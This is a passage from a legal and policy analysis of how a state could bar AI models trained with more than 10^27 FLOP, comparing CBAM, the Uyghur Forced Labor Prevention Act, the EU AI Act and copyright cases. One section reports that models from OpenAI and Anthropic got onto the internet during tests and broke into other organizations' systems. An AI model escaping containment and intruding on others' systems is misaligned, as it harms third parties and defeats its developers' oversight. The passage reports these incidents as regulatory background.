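or about €1,982. The bill grows as the EU phases out free allowances. The table keeps the prices, the benchmark and the correction factor constant.

| Year | CBAM factor | Adjustment (tonnes) | Bill with no foreign carbon price | Bill after €15 a tonne paid abroad |
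|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | 133.6 | €4,982 | €1,982 |
| 2030 | 51.5% | 70.6 | €9,708 | €6,708 |
| 2033 | 14% | 19.2 | €13,562 | €10,562 |
| 2034 | 0% | 0 | €15,000 | €12,000 |

Importers have owed CBAM certificates for goods imported since 1 January 2026, after a period in which they only had to report. They have not yet paid for any, because certificate sales begin on 1 February 2027 (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). The first annual declaration is due by 30 September 2027. Importers of no more than 50 tonnes a year are exempt, except for electricity and hydrogen.

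On 1 December 2026 the EU's lawmakers provisionally agreed to strengthen the system (Council of the EU, *Carbon border adjustment mechanism*, 2026). The deal would add 417 products containing large amounts of steel or aluminium from 2028 (Silva, *EU widens CBAM to 417 downstream goods, retains safeguard clause*, 2026), raising the annual value of the imports covered from about €111 billion to €265 billion. Parliament and the Council still have to adopt it formally.

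### The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act

The United States has banned imports made with forced labour since 1930, but customs officials needed evidence about particular goods or producers before they could stop a shipment. Such evidence was very hard to get in Xinjiang, in western China, where several international auditing firms stopped inspecting factories in 2020 because they could not work freely. The Chinese government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs in the region and moved others into state labour programmes. It denies that these programmes involve forced labour.

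Congress responded in December 2021 by reversing the burden of proof. Since 21 June 2022, US Customs and Border Protection has had to presume that forced labour went into any goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on a government list. The presumption holds until the importer disproves it. By January 2025 the list contained 144 companies and other entities.

The Act sets no minimum share of Xinjiang content, so if a factory in Vietnam sews a shirt from cloth that contains some Xinjiang cotton, the presumption covers the whole shirt. Customs can detain the shipment while the importer gathers evidence. If officials have not made a decision within 30 days of receiving the goods for examination, the goods are treated as excluded by law.

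The importer has two ways to get the goods released. It can accept that they come from Xinjiang or a listed company and seek an exception. To get one, it must follow the government's guidance, answer all of Customs' questions and show by "clear and convincing evidence" that nobody used forced labour. Customs must report every exception to Congress. Or the importer can trace the supply chain and show that nothing in the goods came from Xinjiang or a listed company, in which case the presumption does not apply.

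Importers have relied overwhelmingly on tracing, because proving that workers in Xinjiang were free would require inspections that auditors cannot carry out. The Act therefore works in practice much like a ban on goods from the region, although legally it regulates how they are made.

In July 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security reported that Customs had reviewed more than 9,000 shipments under the Act, worth over $3.4 billion. By August 2025 Customs had reviewed over 16,000 shipments, worth about $3.7 billion, and refused entry to roughly 10,000. These figures count only goods that reached Customs, so they do not measure how much forced labour the Act prevented or how many goods producers sent to other countries instead.

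Under the EU's own forced-labour regulation, which applies from December 2027, authorities must instead establish that forced labour took place, with no presumption against any region. If a company refuses to provide information, they may decide based on the other facts they have.

### Three choices for State A

A's legislators can break these laws down into three decisions: whether to ban imports or put a charge on them, what to judge, and what to do when evidence is missing.

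| Law | If production fails the test | What officials judge | If evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deforestation Regulation | No sale | The plot, with more checks for riskier countries | No sale |
| CBAM | A charge for each tonne of emissions | The plant | A charge based on a high default |
| Uyghur Act | No entry | The region or listed company | No entry |

CBAM can charge for emissions because EU plants may also emit as much as they like if they pay. A does not let domestic developers buy permission for a training run above 10^27 FLOP. If it charged foreign developers for such runs, D could pay to do one abroad, while developers in A would still be barred from them.

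A charge would also be hard to calculate. A steel plant can divide its emissions among the tonnes it produces, but D can serve any number of customers after one run. If A and nine other countries each charged D for all 3 × 10^27 FLOP, D would pay ten times for the same run. They could divide the charge by D's sales in each country, but then a small country's charge might be too low to affect D's plans.

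Judging each plot or plant rewards producers who behave well in badly governed countries. Judging a whole region takes officials less work and is harder to evade with false documents, but it also excludes honest producers. The Deforestation Regulation judges each plot and uses the country only to decide how many checks to make. A could likewise inspect more of the models from countries without a compute limit and still judge each model by its own training run.

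All three laws hold the importer responsible for missing evidence, though importers can shift the burden to producers. A large cocoa company can map its suppliers' farms, but a farmer with two hectares and no land title may lose his buyer because mapping his plot costs too much. CBAM is less strict because a plant without verified data can still sell its steel, though at a higher cost. Under A's current rule, a developer without logs cannot sell its model.

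### A cut-off date for training runs

A could copy the Deforestation Regulation by refusing any model that relies on a training run above 10^27 FLOP carried out after a fixed date. That date could be the day A announced the proposal, because a later one would give developers a reason to rush through large runs before the law took effect. D would also have to identify the data centres it used, as a cocoa importer has to identify the plots where its cocoa was grown.

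The ban on mixing applies well to AI models. If D builds M partly from another developer's weights and cannot show how that developer trained them, A can refuse M as a whole. This gives D a reason to demand records from its suppliers before using their weights.

The date is harder to apply to AI models than to farmland. A farmer who cleared his land in 2015 can replant every year without cutting down more trees, but developers keep updating old models, and each update requires more training. Suppose D completed a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP before the cut-off and adds 5 × 10^26 every year afterwards. If A counts only the later compute for each update, D can keep improving a model that is far above the limit. If A counts the total, D loses its exemption with the first small update.

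A could let D sell the old version unchanged and give it one cumulative allowance for later training. This would still favour D over a newcomer that had not finished a large training run before the cutoff. The Deforestation Regulation is unfair in the same way, since it rewards farmers who cleared forest before 2021. However, a large pre-cutoff model might also help D build its successors.

Coordinates are less useful for data centres than for farms. Satellite archives can show whether a plot was forest in 2020 without the farmer's help. Images of a data centre may show its size and when it was built, but not who rented its computers in March or what they trained. It would also make no sense to disqualify everything from a site because of one run. Developer F might have trained a small, unrelated model in the same building as D, and D could have split its run across several sites.

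### A punitive estimate of compute

A default value would make A's rule less strict. If a developer provided no logs, A would estimate the developer's compute instead of automatically refusing the model. A small developer could then enter the market without disclosing how it trains its models.

Copying CBAM's formula would fail, however. Emissions from plants that make the same kind of steel may differ by a factor of a few, or perhaps twenty between a blast furnace and a plant that melts recycled scrap, but the compute used for AI models differs by factors of thousands. If the average model from B took 10^25 FLOP, a 30 percent mark-up would set the default at 1.3 × 10^25. That is about 1/230 of M's real figure, so D would hide its logs and be admitted.

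Using the highest known values would not solve the problem either. Even the largest publicly known run is below A's limit, so an average of the ten largest would be too.

A would do better to estimate the most compute a developer could have used. If A assumes that H100 chips ran at their full speed of 10^15 operations a second for nine months, roughly the longest worthwhile run, the calculation is

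default = number of chips × 10^15 × 2.4 × 10^7 seconds.

For a site with 700,000 chips, this gives about 1.7 × 10^28 FLOP, and A refuses the model unless the developer proves a lower figure. A developer with fewer than about 42,000 chips gets an estimate below 10^27 FLOP and needs no logs. The estimate is deliberately too high, because with a lower one developers would sometimes benefit from withholding evidence.

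This works only if A knows how many chips the developer used. Measurement is easier under CBAM because customs can weigh the steel, leaving only the emissions per tonne to estimate. A developer that owns 30,000 chips could have rented 300,000 more in another country or built on a model that someone else trained.

A cannot get the missing number from the model itself either. If D publishes M's weights, A can count them and work out how many M uses for each token. If M uses 2 trillion, the run would have reached A's limit after about 83 trillion tokens. But the file does not record whether D stopped there or continued to 250 trillion. If D offers only an API, A cannot count the weights. Better technical proof might fill some of these gaps, but a default cannot replace that proof.

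### A presumption against listed places

A could instead follow the Uyghur Act and presume that any model trained in B, or by a listed developer, relied on a barred run. D would have to disprove this by clear and convincing evidence.

Congress had reason to suspect goods from Xinjiang in general, because it had found that state labour programmes operated across the region. B's lack of a compute limit is much weaker evidence. It shows only that developers there are allowed to carry out runs above 10^27 FLOP, and few have the money or the chips to do so, so the presumption would be wrong about nearly every model from B, including F's.

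If A also copied the phrase "wholly or partly", the error would spread to products built on other developers' models. A company in A might adapt a small model with downloadable weights from B to read medical records, and a hospital's supplier might then build the adapted model into its software. Both would have to investigate a training run that someone else carried out in B, and the original developer might have no reason to help.

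The Act's two ways of escaping the presumption would also have a different effect for AI training. An importer that avoids Xinjiang cotton avoids the suspected labour programmes, if its records are accurate. But D could escape the presumption, as it could an origin ban, by doing the same training run in State C.

A could apply a narrower presumption to data centres anywhere that are large enough for a barred run. Under the nine-month estimate, A would list every site with at least 42,000 H100s or their equivalent, which would draw about 66 megawatts at the largest known site's power per chip. F would no longer be suspected merely for training in B, but it would be if it had rented part of a large site. D could still avoid the list by connecting several smaller sites, so A would also need to presume against linked sites and have some way to learn that they were linked.

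## AI laws and bills that make sale depend on training or origin

Several laws and bills contain parts of State A's condition, but no law in force bars an AI model from sale because its training run was too large. The EU's AI Act sets training-related duties for developers who sell a model in the EU, even if they trained it abroad. Some copyright proposals would apply domestic rules to training done in other countries. The American debate has centred on Chinese models, and the test in the US is usually who made a model or where.

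### Providers and their duties under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. A developer becomes a "provider" when it places such a model on the EU market under its own name, even for free. The Act covers foreign providers as well as European ones. The Act largely exempts models that a company uses only internally or for research before release (Quintais, 2025, *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*).

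D has no obligations to the EU if it trains M in State B and sells it only there, but once D offers M to customers in France, it has to account for what it did in B. This is territorial extension as Scott defines it, because a sale in the EU triggers duties that concern conduct abroad.

Article 53 of the Act gives every provider four main duties:

- keep technical documentation on the model's training and testing, including the computing power used, and give it to regulators on request
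- give technical information to companies that build the model into their products
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

The documentation duty requires D to calculate the compute used in its run in B if it wants to sell M in the EU. State A would need that figure, and a way to check it, to apply its own rule.

### Duties above 10^25 FLOP

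Providers have more obligations if their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once the model's cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. M's training run used 300 times that amount. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Developers book data centres and budget their compute months ahead, so D would know before the run began that M would pass the threshold. If D already planned to sell M in Europe, the Commission could learn of the run before M's weights existed.

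A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that it considers just as capable.

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks of developing, selling or using it. The provider must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Security at the data centre in B is part of how D produced M, so the Act contains a process condition, though a much milder one than A's.

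These duties start early, because the Commission's guidelines define a model's life cycle as beginning with the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training. Anything the same provider does to the model later, before or after release, belongs to the same life cycle, so D could not escape its duties by presenting each update as a new model. D would also have to consider M's risks during the four months of training in B, such as theft of the half-trained weights.

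The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* are not legally binding, but they will guide enforcement. Providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers that had a model on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply.

The Act sets no limit on the size of a training run. D could carry out a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, or one ten times larger, and still sell M in the EU if it did the required testing, documentation and risk reduction.

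### The power to remove a model

The Commission enforces these duties itself through its AI Office. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the four most important articles.

| Article | What the Commission can do | What it could mean for M |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | D hands over its compute figure and training records |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | The Commission or its experts test M |
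| 93 | Order a provider to comply or reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | M leaves the EU market |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | D pays for a breach, or for a false or incomplete answer |

Before issuing an order under Article 93, the Commission will normally talk to the provider, which can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

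To remove M from the market, the Commission would need to find that D had failed in its duties or that M posed a serious risk, while an official in A only has to compare one number with a limit. The Commission might argue that a reckless enough training run was itself a systemic risk, since Article 55 covers risks from development, but it would then have to explain how removing M reduced a danger that had already passed.

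The two laws also respond differently when a provider withholds information. If a provider ignores a formal request, the Commission can issue a second one and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In A, a model can't be sold if its logs are missing. If D earns 20 percent of its revenue in the EU, a year's exclusion from that market would cost it more than six times the maximum fine, so D might well prefer the fine if it had something to hide.

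### The dispute over recital 106

On one reading, the copyright duty in Article 53(1)(c) reaches further into foreign training than anything else in the Act. It requires a provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, for finding and respecting rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining (automated analysis of large amounts of material). EU law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for such mining unless the rights holder has opted out, which a publisher can do by putting machine-readable instructions on its website.

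The article does not mention where training takes place, but recital 106 does. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its aims. Recital 106 states that any provider placing a model on the EU market should meet the copyright duty "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying for training takes place. The stated reason is to prevent providers from gaining an advantage in the EU by training under weaker copyright rules elsewhere. A could give the same reason for its compute limit.

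In an example Quintais borrows from the legal scholar Alexander Peukert, a company trains a model in Japan, where copyright law allows more copying for AI training than EU law does. The company ignores opt-outs by European rights holders and then offers the model in the EU.

A European publisher would probably lose a copyright claim over training done in Japan. Copyright is territorial, so whether copying is lawful depends on the law of the country where it takes place. Even if a European court accepted the case, it would apply Japanese law to the copying. Selling the finished model in Europe is a separate act, and the rules on text and data mining do not cover it.

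Supporters of the recital see it as a market entry requirement. The AI Act applies to foreign providers and works much like a product safety law, so the EU can make respect for opt-outs a condition of sale without claiming that its copyright law governed the copying in Japan. Some scholars go further and argue that the Act gives EU copyright directives direct effect on companies outside the EU.

Quintais rejects both views in a policy brief for a research project that Meta and Google supported. He argues first that a recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot create a duty. Article 53(1)(c) refers only to complying with EU copyright law, and that law does not cover copying in Japan. If the recital requires more, it adds a rule that the article does not contain. He also considers it unreasonable to penalize a company that has obeyed the copyright law that applied to it.

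A court could read the article differently from Quintais. That reading lets a foreign developer avoid the opt-outs by doing all its copying abroad, and the recital is good evidence that lawmakers wanted to prevent this. The article also requires only a policy, and a policy can cover copying that the law itself does not reach. But the argument about legal weight is strong, because a company facing a fine can reasonably expect to find the offence in an article, not only in a recital.

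Scholars have proposed a compromise under which the duty would apply if the provider copied websites from servers in the EU. Quintais doubts this would work. Many sites keep copies on servers around the world to load faster, and the EU's Court of Justice has refused to base jurisdiction on a server of uncertain location. Even if investigators found the server, they would have to decide how much the copying there mattered to the whole training process.

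His objection is stronger against the wording of the AI Act than against market-access conditions in general. The EU's cosmetics rules penalize companies at the point of sale for relying on animal tests done abroad, but the EU wrote that ban into a binding article. If lawmakers moved recital 106 into Article 53, the copying in Japan would remain lawful, and the publisher still could not sue over it. But the Commission could act against the model, because the Act would use copyright law only as a standard for what may be sold. A would need to put its compute limit in the text of its statute for the same reason.

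The EU has not settled whether recital 106 extends copyright duties to training abroad. Providers can follow a code of practice to show that they meet their duties. Quintais writes that earlier drafts of the code mentioned the recital or suggested that signatories would voluntarily respect opt-outs abroad, and that the third draft no longer mentioned the recital. In March 2026 the European Parliament requested a market ban, which would be largely unnecessary if the recital already had that effect.

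### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect (Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing to provide information (Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

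The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office has also set up separate channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. These channels may bring it evidence that a provider would not volunteer.

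Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how leading developers protect their models, including physically, from theft by people or AI systems. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators. The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies, which Virkkunen said had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

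The questions about theft are an example of territorial extension, because a company that sells models in Europe has to explain how it guards a data centre in America.

The Commission came under more pressure over the summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had got onto the internet during tests and broken into other organizations' systems. On 11 September, spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to AFP's report of the briefing, which Cornelißen quotes. Cornelißen thinks this was the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned recall in connection with particular incidents.

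So far the Commission has relied on asking questions. It confirmed in September that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on an incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. By late November it was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

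In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers incidents during testing, because it exempts research, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks.

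In four months of enforcement, the Commission has obtained answers from two foreign developers about what happened inside their laboratories, without sending inspectors outside Europe. It has not taken either company's models off the market, and its information comes largely from the companies it is questioning. In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims, including those about compute. They also want the Commission to be ready to go as far as removing a model from the market.

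### Copyright rules for models trained abroad

British law already contains a test much like State A's, which depends on whether A would have halted D's run. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a photo agency tried to use this test against an image generator. Getty dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in the UK. It still argued that the model was an infringing copy that Stability had imported. In November 2025 the High Court in London accepted that an "article" could be intangible, but it rejected the claim because the weights did not store copies of Getty's pictures. A test for infringing copies depends on what the product contains, even if how it was made also matters under the law.

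In January 2025 the House of Lords tried to regulate training directly by adding a clause to the Data (Use and Access) Bill. The clause would have required operators of AI models with links to the UK to comply with British copyright law wherever they trained the models. The House of Commons removed it. The Act that Parliament passed in June 2025 addressed copyright and AI only by requiring the government to report on them.

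In December 2025, a working paper from a committee of India's commerce ministry proposed a compulsory licence that would let AI developers train on any work they could lawfully access. In return, developers would pay royalties out of the revenue from their models. Because payment would depend on revenue, India could in principle apply the scheme to a model trained abroad once the developer started selling it in India.

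India's proposal resembles the EU's carbon charge, while the Lords' clause and the European Parliament's proposed ban resemble the Deforestation Regulation. A charge makes more sense for copyright than for A's compute limit, because a royalty can compensate an author for copying.

### American measures against Chinese models

In January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would prohibit imports of AI technology and intellectual property developed or produced in China, regardless of the size of a model's training run.

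Such a ban leaves two gaps. A Chinese company could train its next model in Malaysia and argue that it had not developed the model in China. An American company could also take Chinese weights that are already in the United States, train them further and sell the result under its own name. Congress would have to decide how much Chinese work makes a product Chinese. The word "contributed" raises the same problem in A.

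In January 2025, the US Department of Commerce issued a rule banning the sale of connected cars that contain certain software from companies that China or Russia owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. The ban starts with the 2027 model year and covers software for automated driving. A Chinese company cannot avoid it by moving its programmers to another country, because the ban depends on who controls the developer.

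By 2026 the debate had turned to Chinese models with downloadable weights, which American companies were adopting because they were cheap, effective and easy to adapt. The Republican chairs of two House committees called this adoption a security risk in a report on 20 November 2026. The report lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, according to The Record's "US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen" (November 2026). The chairs recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing American open models as an alternative.

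These recommendations are narrower than Hawley's bill because they would leave most private companies free to use Chinese models. But like the bill, they would restrict models based on where they come from. An origin test makes sense if the concern is that the Chinese government could plant hidden behaviour in a model or exploit America's dependence on it. It does little to limit very large training runs, since most Chinese models would fall well below A's limit and an American run above it would be unaffected.

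### Models trained on another model's answers

American companies also object to how some foreign developers train their models. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms forbid. A law that refused market entry to models trained this way would be a true process condition, because it would apply to developers from any country and would admit a Chinese model trained without such distillation.

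The United States might not need an entirely new law for this. In *TianRui*, the trade commission excluded railway wheels because their maker had misused trade secrets in China, and an American developer could try to bring a similar complaint against a model. The developer would have to show that its own model's answers to customers were trade secrets, or that copying them was another kind of unfair competition. It would also face *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission*, a 2015 case in which the appeals court that had upheld the *TianRui* exclusion held that the commission's power covers physical goods and not data sent electronically.

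Evidence of copying would be easier to obtain than evidence of compute in one respect, because part of it is already in the country that wants to enforce the rule. To copy an American model's answers through an API, a foreign developer has to send millions of questions to the American company's machines, and the company can keep records of them. Investigators would still have to connect the accounts that asked the questions with the model later offered for sale, and a careful developer could buy the answers through intermediaries.

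D's training run leaves no such trail in A, because D can train M without contacting anyone there.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026 comes closest to A's domestic halt. According to their official summary, no person or entity may "develop or deploy" superintelligent AI. The summary has no separate rule for systems made abroad, but it does not exempt them from the ban on deployment either, so a company in the United States could not deploy a superintelligent model that D had trained in B.

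This limit is based on capability, so it would not exclude M if M fell short of superintelligence, no matter how large its training run was. The definition covers systems that match or exceed human performance, as well as any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

The definition also covers a system that someone can "easily" modify to match human performance, so it is harder for a developer to comply by selling a weakened version of a powerful model. If D trained M to refuse difficult tasks and a customer could undo this in an afternoon, the ban would still apply. The ban would probably not apply to a much smaller model that D had distilled from M, even though D would have carried out the same training run to make it.

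The pause on advanced AI development leaves a larger gap. Until the new agency has written its rules, developers in the United States would have to stop work on advanced systems that might be well short of superintelligence. If D did the same work in B during the pause and then offered M to American customers, nothing in the summary would keep M out on the ground that an American developer could not have trained it. Once the agency is running, it will review models before deployment and could decide to ask how the developer trained them. Without a rule that takes training into account, the pause would put American developers at the disadvantage that recital 106 is meant to prevent for European ones.

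Congress could close this gap with one sentence barring the deployment of any model whose development would have violated the pause had it happened in the United States. The agency would then need evidence about training in B. The bill's penalties, which include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, would not help much in getting it. American authorities could bar D from doing business in the United States and prosecute employees who travelled there, but they could not dissolve a company that exists under B's law.

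For training abroad, the bill instead makes it US policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls. Export controls would stop D's training run only if D needed American chips. If D already had enough chips, or could buy them elsewhere, the United States would still have to decide whether to allow M into its market.

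## What counts as entering a market when the product is a model

A model can be sold in a country without entering it. If a developer sells customers in country A only API access from country B, no copy of the model crosses the border, so a customs officer can't stop it at a port as one could stop a shipment of timber. Country A's market-access condition applies when somebody offers the model to customers there, so its statute has to define an offer and say who must stop a prohibited one.

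### Five routes from B to users in A

| Route | What reaches A | Link with A's territory | Whom A can order to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| API served from B | M's answers | D's sales to customers in A | D's subsidiary in A, business customers, payment companies |
| Hosting in A | A copy of the weights | The copy, the machines and the host | The cloud company |
| Free download | A copy for every user who downloads it | The downloads | The download site, if it has staff or assets in A; business users |
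| App that calls M | The app and M's answers | Sales of the app in A | The app's maker, app stores |
| Product designed with M's help | The product | Sales of the product in A | The importer or seller |

A has the most control over a model hosted in data centres on its territory, because its inspectors can enter the building and it can order the cloud company to delete the model file. If D instead sells access through an API from servers abroad, it is just as clearly doing business in A, but A can't reach the machines. A can still forbid its companies to buy access, order banks to refuse payments to D and tell internet providers to block D's servers. Individuals can get around a block with software that makes them appear to be in another country, but a hospital is unlikely to run its records system that way.

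A also has to distinguish an offer in A from a website that is merely visible there. If D refuses payments from A and blocks internet addresses in A, D is not selling there just because one resident gets past the block.

With an app, D may have no dealings with A. Suppose company P, in State C, sells a travel app in A, and the app passes users' questions to M. A can order P to use another model or leave the market. The order is easy to obey because P can change models overnight, but P can switch back just as quickly, and users may not notice.

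The link to M is weakest for a product designed with M's help. If a company in B uses M to discover a drug and sells the drug in A, the drug contains no weights, and using it sends no queries to B. A could still refuse the drug, much as the Uyghur Act covers a shirt with a little Xinjiang cotton. But no laboratory test would show whether the chemists had used M, and the same rule would cover bridges, tax advice and much software. A would do better to limit its condition to models and the services that run on them. The condition should still cover models distilled from M because, unlike a drug, they can replace M for many customers.

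### ClearCorrect and the meaning of "articles"

The United States already has a statute for excluding imports because of unfair acts abroad, which the trade commission used against TianRui's railway wheels. In *ClearCorrect Operating, LLC v. ITC* (2015), the Federal Circuit, which had also heard the TianRui case, decided whether the statute applies to data.

ClearCorrect made plastic aligners that straighten teeth in small steps. Its American company scanned a model of the patient's teeth and sent the scan over the internet to an affiliate in Pakistan. The affiliate moved each tooth to its final position on screen, created a digital model for every step in between and sent the files back. The American company then 3D-printed the models and moulded the aligners on them. A customer who uses M through an API similarly sends a request abroad, where the work is done, and receives only the result.

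A competitor, Align Technology, complained to the commission that ClearCorrect was infringing its patents. In April 2014 the commission largely agreed. It found, in part, that the affiliate had used patented methods in Pakistan to produce the files, and that importing them was therefore unlawful. For a time, then, an American agency had applied a process condition to data. The commission ordered ClearCorrect to stop, but suspended the order during the appeal.

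The appeals court reversed the decision in November 2015. The statute gives the commission power over unfair acts in the importation of "articles", a word that Congress took from a 1922 tariff law and never defined. The commission relied on a 1924 dictionary to argue that an article was any identifiable item that people might trade. The majority preferred dictionaries from 1911, 1922 and 1931, which defined an article as a "material thing", and concluded, over Judge Newman's dissent, that Congress had clearly excluded electronic transmissions.

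The majority pointed out that the files had not arrived on a physical medium such as a compact disk or thumb drive. On that reasoning, the commission might be able to exclude M's weights if a courier brought them into the country on a hard drive, but not if D sent the same file by cable.

The decision interprets one old statute and does not limit what Congress could write into a new one. But it shows that A cannot rely on its customs law. If A's legislators forbid anyone to "import" M, a judge may decide that D has not imported it, because D sends only answers.

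### Getty Images and weights as an imported article

The High Court in London read the same word differently in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Stability had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, partly on Getty's photographs, probably in the United States. Getty sued in January 2023. By the end of the trial in June 2025, its remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported an "article" that was an "infringing copy".

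According to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that an article can be intangible, partly because the statute defines copying to include storage "in any medium by electronic means". She also drew on earlier cases, including one from 2004 in which a memory chip counted as an infringing article for the fraction of a second it held a copy of a computer game's data. She then found that Stability had imported the model by offering the weights for download in the UK, where people downloaded them.

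D would therefore import M into the UK if it published the weights and someone in Leeds downloaded them. If that person used an API instead, it would be much harder to say that D had imported M, because the weights would stay in B.

Getty lost because it claimed only that making the model in the UK would have infringed copyright, not that the weights contained its photographs. The judge decided that something has to be a copy to count as an infringing copy. Sookman (2025) quotes the technical evidence the judge accepted. One training dataset was about 220 terabytes and the weights were 3.44 gigabytes, about 64,000 times smaller, so the weights could not have stored all the images. She considered Stability's copying during development irrelevant because the finished weights had never held a copy.

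A's legislators could avoid this result by leaving out the word "copy". Getty would have had a much stronger case under a law that worked like A's condition and banned importing any article whose making would have infringed copyright in the UK.

Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim because some of the generated pictures carried versions of the Getty or iStock watermark. Stability blamed the users who had asked for the pictures, but the judge held that Stability was responsible because it had trained the model and controlled how it worked. She rejected a comparison with eBay and Amazon, which merely list or store other people's goods (Lambert, 2025, *Getty Images (US) Inc and others v Stability AI Ltd*). She found that the watermarks were likely to confuse people whether they had downloaded the model, used Stability's developer platform or used its app.

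Trade mark law could cover all of these users because it depends on commercial use of a sign in the UK, wherever the weights are. A should likewise define entry by the service that customers in A receive.

The copyright ruling may not last. In December 2025 the judge allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". She wrote that the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" and for software generally (Tobitt 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*). Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*), and Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* lists the appeal as pending. If Getty wins, copyright owners could keep weights out of the UK because of how a developer trained them abroad. That would be closer to A's condition than any AI law now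 in force, although it would depend on private claims.

In 2026 the regional court in Munich went further, ruling against Suno, an American company whose model generates music, in a case brought by the collecting society GEMA. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court found infringement both in the training in the United States and, in Germany, in the model itself, which had memorised songs. The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which loses some detail but still contains the music. The evidence differed from Getty's because the songs could be extracted from the model.

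The Munich court applied American copyright law to the training itself, and its ruling includes 30 pages on fair use. A could not copy this approach, because D's run is legal under B's law.

### The European Commission's list of routes

The argument about articles and imports doesn't arise under the EU's AI Act. A developer's duties begin when it places a model on the EU market. The European Commission interprets this as first making the model available there, whether through an API, a download, a cloud service, an app or "other means". D would therefore place M on the market by selling API access to a business in Lyon, even if the weights never left B. Selling a drug in Lyon that was designed using M would not make M available in this sense, because the drug's buyers get no access to M.

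The Commission's final guidelines of July 2025 also add a rule for developers who try to stay out of the EU market, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares them with a working paper. A developer may not count as the provider if it clearly excludes the EU, including the use of its model in other companies' products for the EU. In that case, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU counts as the provider instead.

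Under a similar rule in A, P could not sell its travel app there until it proved how D trained M. D has no business in A to protect, so it might refuse to give P the data-centre logs. P would then have to use another model, and A would have kept M out of its market without ordering D to do anything.

A foreign provider must also appoint a representative in the EU before it places a model on the market. Developers of free, open-source models can be exempt, but not if the model poses systemic risk, as the Act would presume M does. A could copy this requirement to have someone it can contact and, if the statute allows, fine.

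The Commission's treatment of modified models would suit A less well, because A's condition has to cover every adapted version of M, however small the change. Under the Commission's approach, a company that adapts someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For M, a third is 10^27 FLOP, so almost nobody who adapted it would qualify, and any company that did would have duties only for its own changes. This is sensible for paperwork, since it spares small companies from documenting training they did not do.

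The EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently from the Commission, so A would be safer listing the routes in its statute.

### Renting computers and hosting models

"Cloud access" can mean that a foreign developer rents computers to train a model, or that a cloud company runs a finished model for customers. One company may offer both services from the same building, but A needs different laws for them.

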